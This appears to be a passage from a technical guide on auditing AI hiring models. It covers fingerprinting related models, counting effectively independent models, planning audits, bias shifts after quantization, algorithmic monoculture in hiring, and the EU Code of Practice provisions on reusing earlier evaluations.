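For each model, the auditor should record the base model, the post-training data, any models whose outputs the developer used in training, and any compression. Developers often document some of these details, but their documentation can be incomplete, and commercial services don't always run the model they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't match Meta's released versions.

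When documentation doesn't show which models a model is related to, the auditor can look for a fingerprint, a measurable pattern that related models share. The choice of method depends mostly on the auditor's level of access to the models.

With a model's parameters, the auditor doesn't even need to run it. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared the matrices of parameters in each layer. For a matrix $W$ with singular values $\sigma_i$, they calculated

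$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

which is the same as squaring every entry, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Doing this for every layer gives a profile of the model from its first layer to its last, and the correlation between two profiles measures how closely the models are related. In tests on more than 110 pairs of open-weight models, pairs with the same base scored close to 1. The score also separated different-sized models in one series from unrelated models better than earlier methods did. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models averaged 0.48, between those two groups.

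Because models with the same base all score close to 1, Chen and colleagues use another score to tell them apart. It compares the main directions in two models' matrices and falls as post-training rotates those directions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.98 against a copy fine-tuned on a tenth of a public instruction dataset, 0.89 against a copy fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.81 against Meta's own Instruct version. Qwen3 4B scored 0.21 against its Instruct version. This score could help an auditor find the related models that post-training changed most, although a large change in the parameters does not necessarily change how a model treats applicants.

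Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, used activations to identify a model's base family, which also requires access to the model's internals. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests, averaged its activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction, called a refusal vector, was nearly unrelated between independently trained models. Using it, they identified the correct base family for all 76 derived models they tested, which came from six families.

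Those 76 models were compressed, fine-tuned, merged with other models or fitted with adapters. Other changes weaken the fingerprint. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with many parameters removed had a similarity of only about 0.3 to other Llama derivatives, and DeepSeek's distilled version had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.63 to the less altered derivatives. Both are above the 0.2 threshold Xu and Sheng suggest for recognising a relative. But an auditor couldn't tell from a match with Llama that DeepSeek-R1 had written the distilled model's training text.

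Commercial models that return only text can be compared by their answers to simple questions. Bruckner asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour, in four languages, repeating each question up to 30 times. Qwen3-Max always chose 42 when asked in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner then compared the distributions of answers and assigned each model to the family of the model whose answers were most similar. This cost about $0.21 per model and gave the correct family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. The method was right in 88 percent of the cases where it picked Llama but only half of those where it picked Qwen. It also requires models to answer without reasoning first, so Bruckner left out those whose reasoning can't be switched off.

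Heavy post-training can hide a model's base from this test. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B is built on Llama, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama model's. The test can also reveal a possible relationship that nobody has documented. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of a single model's answers (0.140). Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not proof of where the model came from. Still, an organisation that uses both Palmyra X5 and Qwen shouldn't assume they are independent.

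Models can also be identified from their ordinary text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier that could tell which of eight models had written a response 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. Each model came from a different family, and the classifier had trained on text from all eight. The result suggests that an auditor can check whether a service is running a known model, but not that they can place an unfamiliar model in its family. The researchers could also tell distilled students from their teachers between 75 and nearly 100 percent of the time, so a student's text may not resemble its teacher's.

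### Counting independent models

Related models give an auditor less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Suppose the effect sizes of $n$ models each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models, it would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

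$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Every model counts fully if $r$ is 0, and any number of models counts as one if $r$ is 1. Three models with a correlation of 0.77, the average Spiro found for forecasting errors, count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent models, while five of them would count as 1.96. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent. The formula assumes that all pairs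 are equally correlated, but the actual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A calculation without that assumption gave almost the same result, 2.16.

The correlation between models varies a good deal by task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average of 0.206 among ten models that judged answers, which makes them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the outputs of five models had a correlation of about 0.52, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent models.

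An auditor who is looking for a hidden influence can't borrow any of these values. Spiro's is too high even for forecasting, because every model's error contains the same outcome. More importantly, these values describe whether models give the same answers or make the same mistakes on individual questions. To decide how many related models to audit, the auditor needs to know how similar their effect sizes are. If the models fall into groups, such as those with the same base, then

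$$r = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

In the cross-tuning experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, the base model accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in cognitive biases. That makes $r$ about 0.12 for models that share only a base, so three of them would count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.12) = 2.4 independent models. For those biases, auditing one model would reveal little about other models built on the same base. If an influence depended entirely on the base model, $r$ would be 1 and one audit would be enough.

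To estimate $r$ for a particular influence, the auditor has to test at least two models in each of several groups and subtract measurement noise from the variance within groups. Without that correction, models in the same group look less alike than they are. Suppose the variance between groups is 2 and the measured variance within groups is 1.64. If each effect size has a standard error of 0.8 points, noise accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance within groups, leaving 1. The correlation is then 2/(2 + 1) ≈ 0.67, compared with 2/(2 + 1.64) ≈ 0.55 without the correction.

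### Dividing six audits among twelve models

Suppose a recruitment platform uses twelve models and can afford six full audits. They are built on four base models, with three versions of each: the developer's chat version, one tuned on a public instruction dataset, and one distilled from a reasoning model. All four distilled versions have the same teacher. The table gives the percentage of the platform's decisions that each model makes.

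| | Chat version | Public data | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| **Base B** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **Base C** | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Base D** | 8 | 2 | 10 |

If the influence comes from the base model, the models fall into four groups, one per base. The auditor should test the most used model in each group, then use the remaining two audits to check the assumption by testing a second model on base A and a second on base B.

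If a hidden influence depends on post-training, the models fall into six groups, because each developer has its own recipe for the chat version. Six audits cover each recipe once and leave no audits for checks.

If it follows neither, a result applies only to the model tested. The auditor should then choose the six most used models.

| The influence follows | Models to audit | Decisions covered directly |
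|---|---|---|
| **The base** | A chat, A distilled, B chat, B distilled, C public, D distilled | 73% |
| **The post-training** | A chat, B chat, C chat, D chat, C public, B distilled | 70% |
| **Neither** | A chat, B chat, B distilled, C public, D chat, D distilled | 75% |

The auditor usually won't know which case applies. The research on cross-tuning and post-training offers some guidance, but its results differ from one influence to another. A chat, B chat, B distilled and C public appear in all three plans, so the auditor can test those first and then D distilled, which appears in two. These five models allow one comparison between models with the same base (B chat and B distilled) and one between models with the same post-training (B distilled and D distilled).

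These invented effect sizes, in percentage points, show how the results could guide the last audit:

| B chat | B distilled | D distilled | What the influence seems to follow | Last audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 | The base | A distilled, to check another base |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | The post-training | D chat, the most used untested recipe |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | Neither alone | D chat, the most used untested model |

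If each result has a standard error of 0.8 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gaps of more than 3 points in the table would be clear, but two models with equal scores could still differ by about 2 points. Each pattern also depends on only one or two comparisons, so the auditor should use it to guide the last audit, not as a finding about the influence. Because the plans favour heavily used models, the average of the six results may not describe the other six.

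### What one result implies about another model

An auditor can easily make two opposite mistakes: assuming that a clean result carries over to a related model, and assuming that changing supplier removes an influence. The same calculation shows what is wrong with both. Suppose that, across all models, the preference for women in hiring averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, and that relatives have a correlation of $r$. If one model has an effect size of $x$, the best estimate for a relative is

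$$3 + r(x - 3)$$

If an audit finds no preference, so that $x$ is 0, and $r$ is 0.12, the best estimate for a relative is still 2.6 points. Even if $r$ is 0.8, the estimate is 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.2, so a preference of nearly 3 points would not be surprising. Measurement error weakens the inference further. Two Llama models differed this much in the audit by Gao and colleagues.

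An audit that finds no hidden influences may have missed some in the audited model itself. With 1,336 pairs and a correction for testing 50 concepts, the paired test would miss a 3-point preference about 36 percent of the time. If the auditor already suspected that preference and tested it alone at the 0.05 level, the miss rate would fall to about 5 percent. A search for hidden influences can also find nothing because the model openly cites the feature, as Grok did with minority status in admissions. A related model might respond to the same feature without citing it.

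For a model from an unrelated supplier, $r$ might be 0. The best estimate is then the average, 3 points, whatever the old model's effect was. An employer who replaces a model with a 5-point preference should expect the preference to shrink to about 3 points, not to disappear. The correlation describes only how models vary around their average, so it can be 0 even when every model favours women.

Changing suppliers is more likely to help with an influence that few models have, such as Qwen's preference for China. Even then, the new supplier's model may be built on the same base. The employer should run the same pairs on the replacement before switching.

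### When to audit again

An audit applies to one version of a model used in one way. A new audit is needed after a change of base model, a change in post-training, or training on another model's outputs, because any of these can introduce or change an influence. A new prompt can matter as much as a new model, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about the employer to the prompt.

Compression is easier to overlook because the compressed model usually keeps the original's name. Quantization, the usual method, saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed each of ten models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in five ways. They compared the 50 compressed models with the originals on 13 tests of social bias.

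On some tests, compression changed many answers without significantly changing the overall bias score, because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Between 13 and 14 percent of answers flipped on two multiple-choice tests, and 21 percent switched between biased and unbiased in a test of longer conversations. Answers that the original model was unsure about were much more likely to change. Compression to 4 bits significantly changed 9 to 13 percent of the overall scores, depending on the method, compared with about 2 percent for compression to 8 bits. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

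Some groups were affected much more than others. In one 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 14B, the share of biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 percentage points. In a 4-bit version of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the share of biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points. The paper's introduction describes changes of this size as occurring in the same model, but its detailed results show them in these two different models. Averaged over the five compressed versions of the 14B model, the changes were −10.3 points for short people and +7 for men. Averaged over all the models, they were only −1.1 and +1.6.

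None of the tests involved hiring. The two closest involved predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and whether a person will default on a loan, and compression barely changed the overall score on either. But the overall score also barely changed on the test with the large shifts for short people and men, so these results are only partly reassuring. Borderline applicants are probably most at risk, since the model's decisions about them are the least certain. An auditor can check for such shifts by running the same résumé pairs through the original and compressed versions and comparing the effect sizes for each group.

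Buyers may not know that a provider has compressed a model. Bruckner compared providers offering the same model, and in ten of 34 comparisons the answers differed by more than those of the most similar 5 percent of pairs of different models. Compression or updated parameters could explain this. An organisation should therefore audit the exact service it uses. It can also repeat the one-word questions regularly to check for changes in the model. A test with 240 questions costs a few cents at most, but it accepts about one in ten false identities and rejects about one in ten true ones. A changed fingerprint is therefore a reason to run the paired résumés again, but it doesn't show that the influence has changed.

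### Why shared influences do more harm

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same or very similar models. In hiring, the main worry is that the same people get rejected everywhere.

Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, each of which accepts 30 percent of applicants, and one group's acceptance rate falls to 27 percent wherever a model has a certain influence. The chance of rejection by all ten depends on how widely they share the influence and whether their decisions are independent:

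| Employers' models | Without the influence | With it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent, one has the influence** | 2.8% | 2.9% | 0.1 points |
| **Independent, all have the influence** | 2.8% | 4.3% | 1.5 points |
| **All employers use one model and get the same decision** | 70% | 73% | 3 points |

An influence that would hardly matter at one employer therefore matters much more when it affects decisions at every employer. Real models fall between the last two rows because their decisions are correlated but not identical.

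In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview when 20 firms chose their models at random. The share was somewhat higher when the firms used models from one company or only the latest models. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same top quarter of applicants, and the other 75 percent would get no interview.

Monoculture also has possible benefits. Peng and Garg had argued on theoretical grounds that firms still have the same number of jobs to fill, so about as many people get hired, and those who receive offers tend to receive several and can choose among them. Kim and colleagues tested this argument in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When every firm used the same model, the people who were hired got jobs they preferred, but firms did worse because the best applicants were less likely to be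 hired.

This average counts only applicants who got a job, so it isn't evidence that monoculture helps a group the model disfavours. The same simulations suggest that applicants from such a group would have trouble overcoming this disadvantage by applying more widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms' preferences were random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

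A regulator should therefore prioritize models used widely across a market, even if each employer uses them for only a few decisions. An individual employer's audit can't show how often other employers reject the same people. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied the effects of several firms sharing one.

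### What the EU code lets developers infer

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out when a developer may rely on an earlier model's evaluation. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, covers only general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The chapter doesn't cover the hiring or lending systems that other companies build on those models.

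A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know enough about the reference model. Under the Code, developers are presumed to know enough about their own models. For another company's model, this presumption applies only if the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters, so a competitor's clean audit is not enough.

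The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee a materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as in their design, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

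The developer must allow a wide enough safety margin for missing information and measurement error. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer also doesn't need to update the report every six months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers need not publish summaries for models that qualify. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

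Even without this status, a developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. But it must update its report when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The European Commission's examples of possible reasons include further post-training, new tools, changed uses and serious incidents involving a similar model. If the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

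These rules would often leave hidden influences on hiring unexamined. Every developer under the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists discriminatory bias only as a possible source of risk, and non-discrimination as one of many concerns to consider when looking for further risks. Even if a developer did assess discrimination, the benchmark condition could be too easy to meet, because an overall bias score can stay the same while the treatment of particular groups changes, as happened in the compressed models. To rely on an earlier result for hiring, a developer would need to run the same paired résumés on both models and compare the effect sizes for each group.
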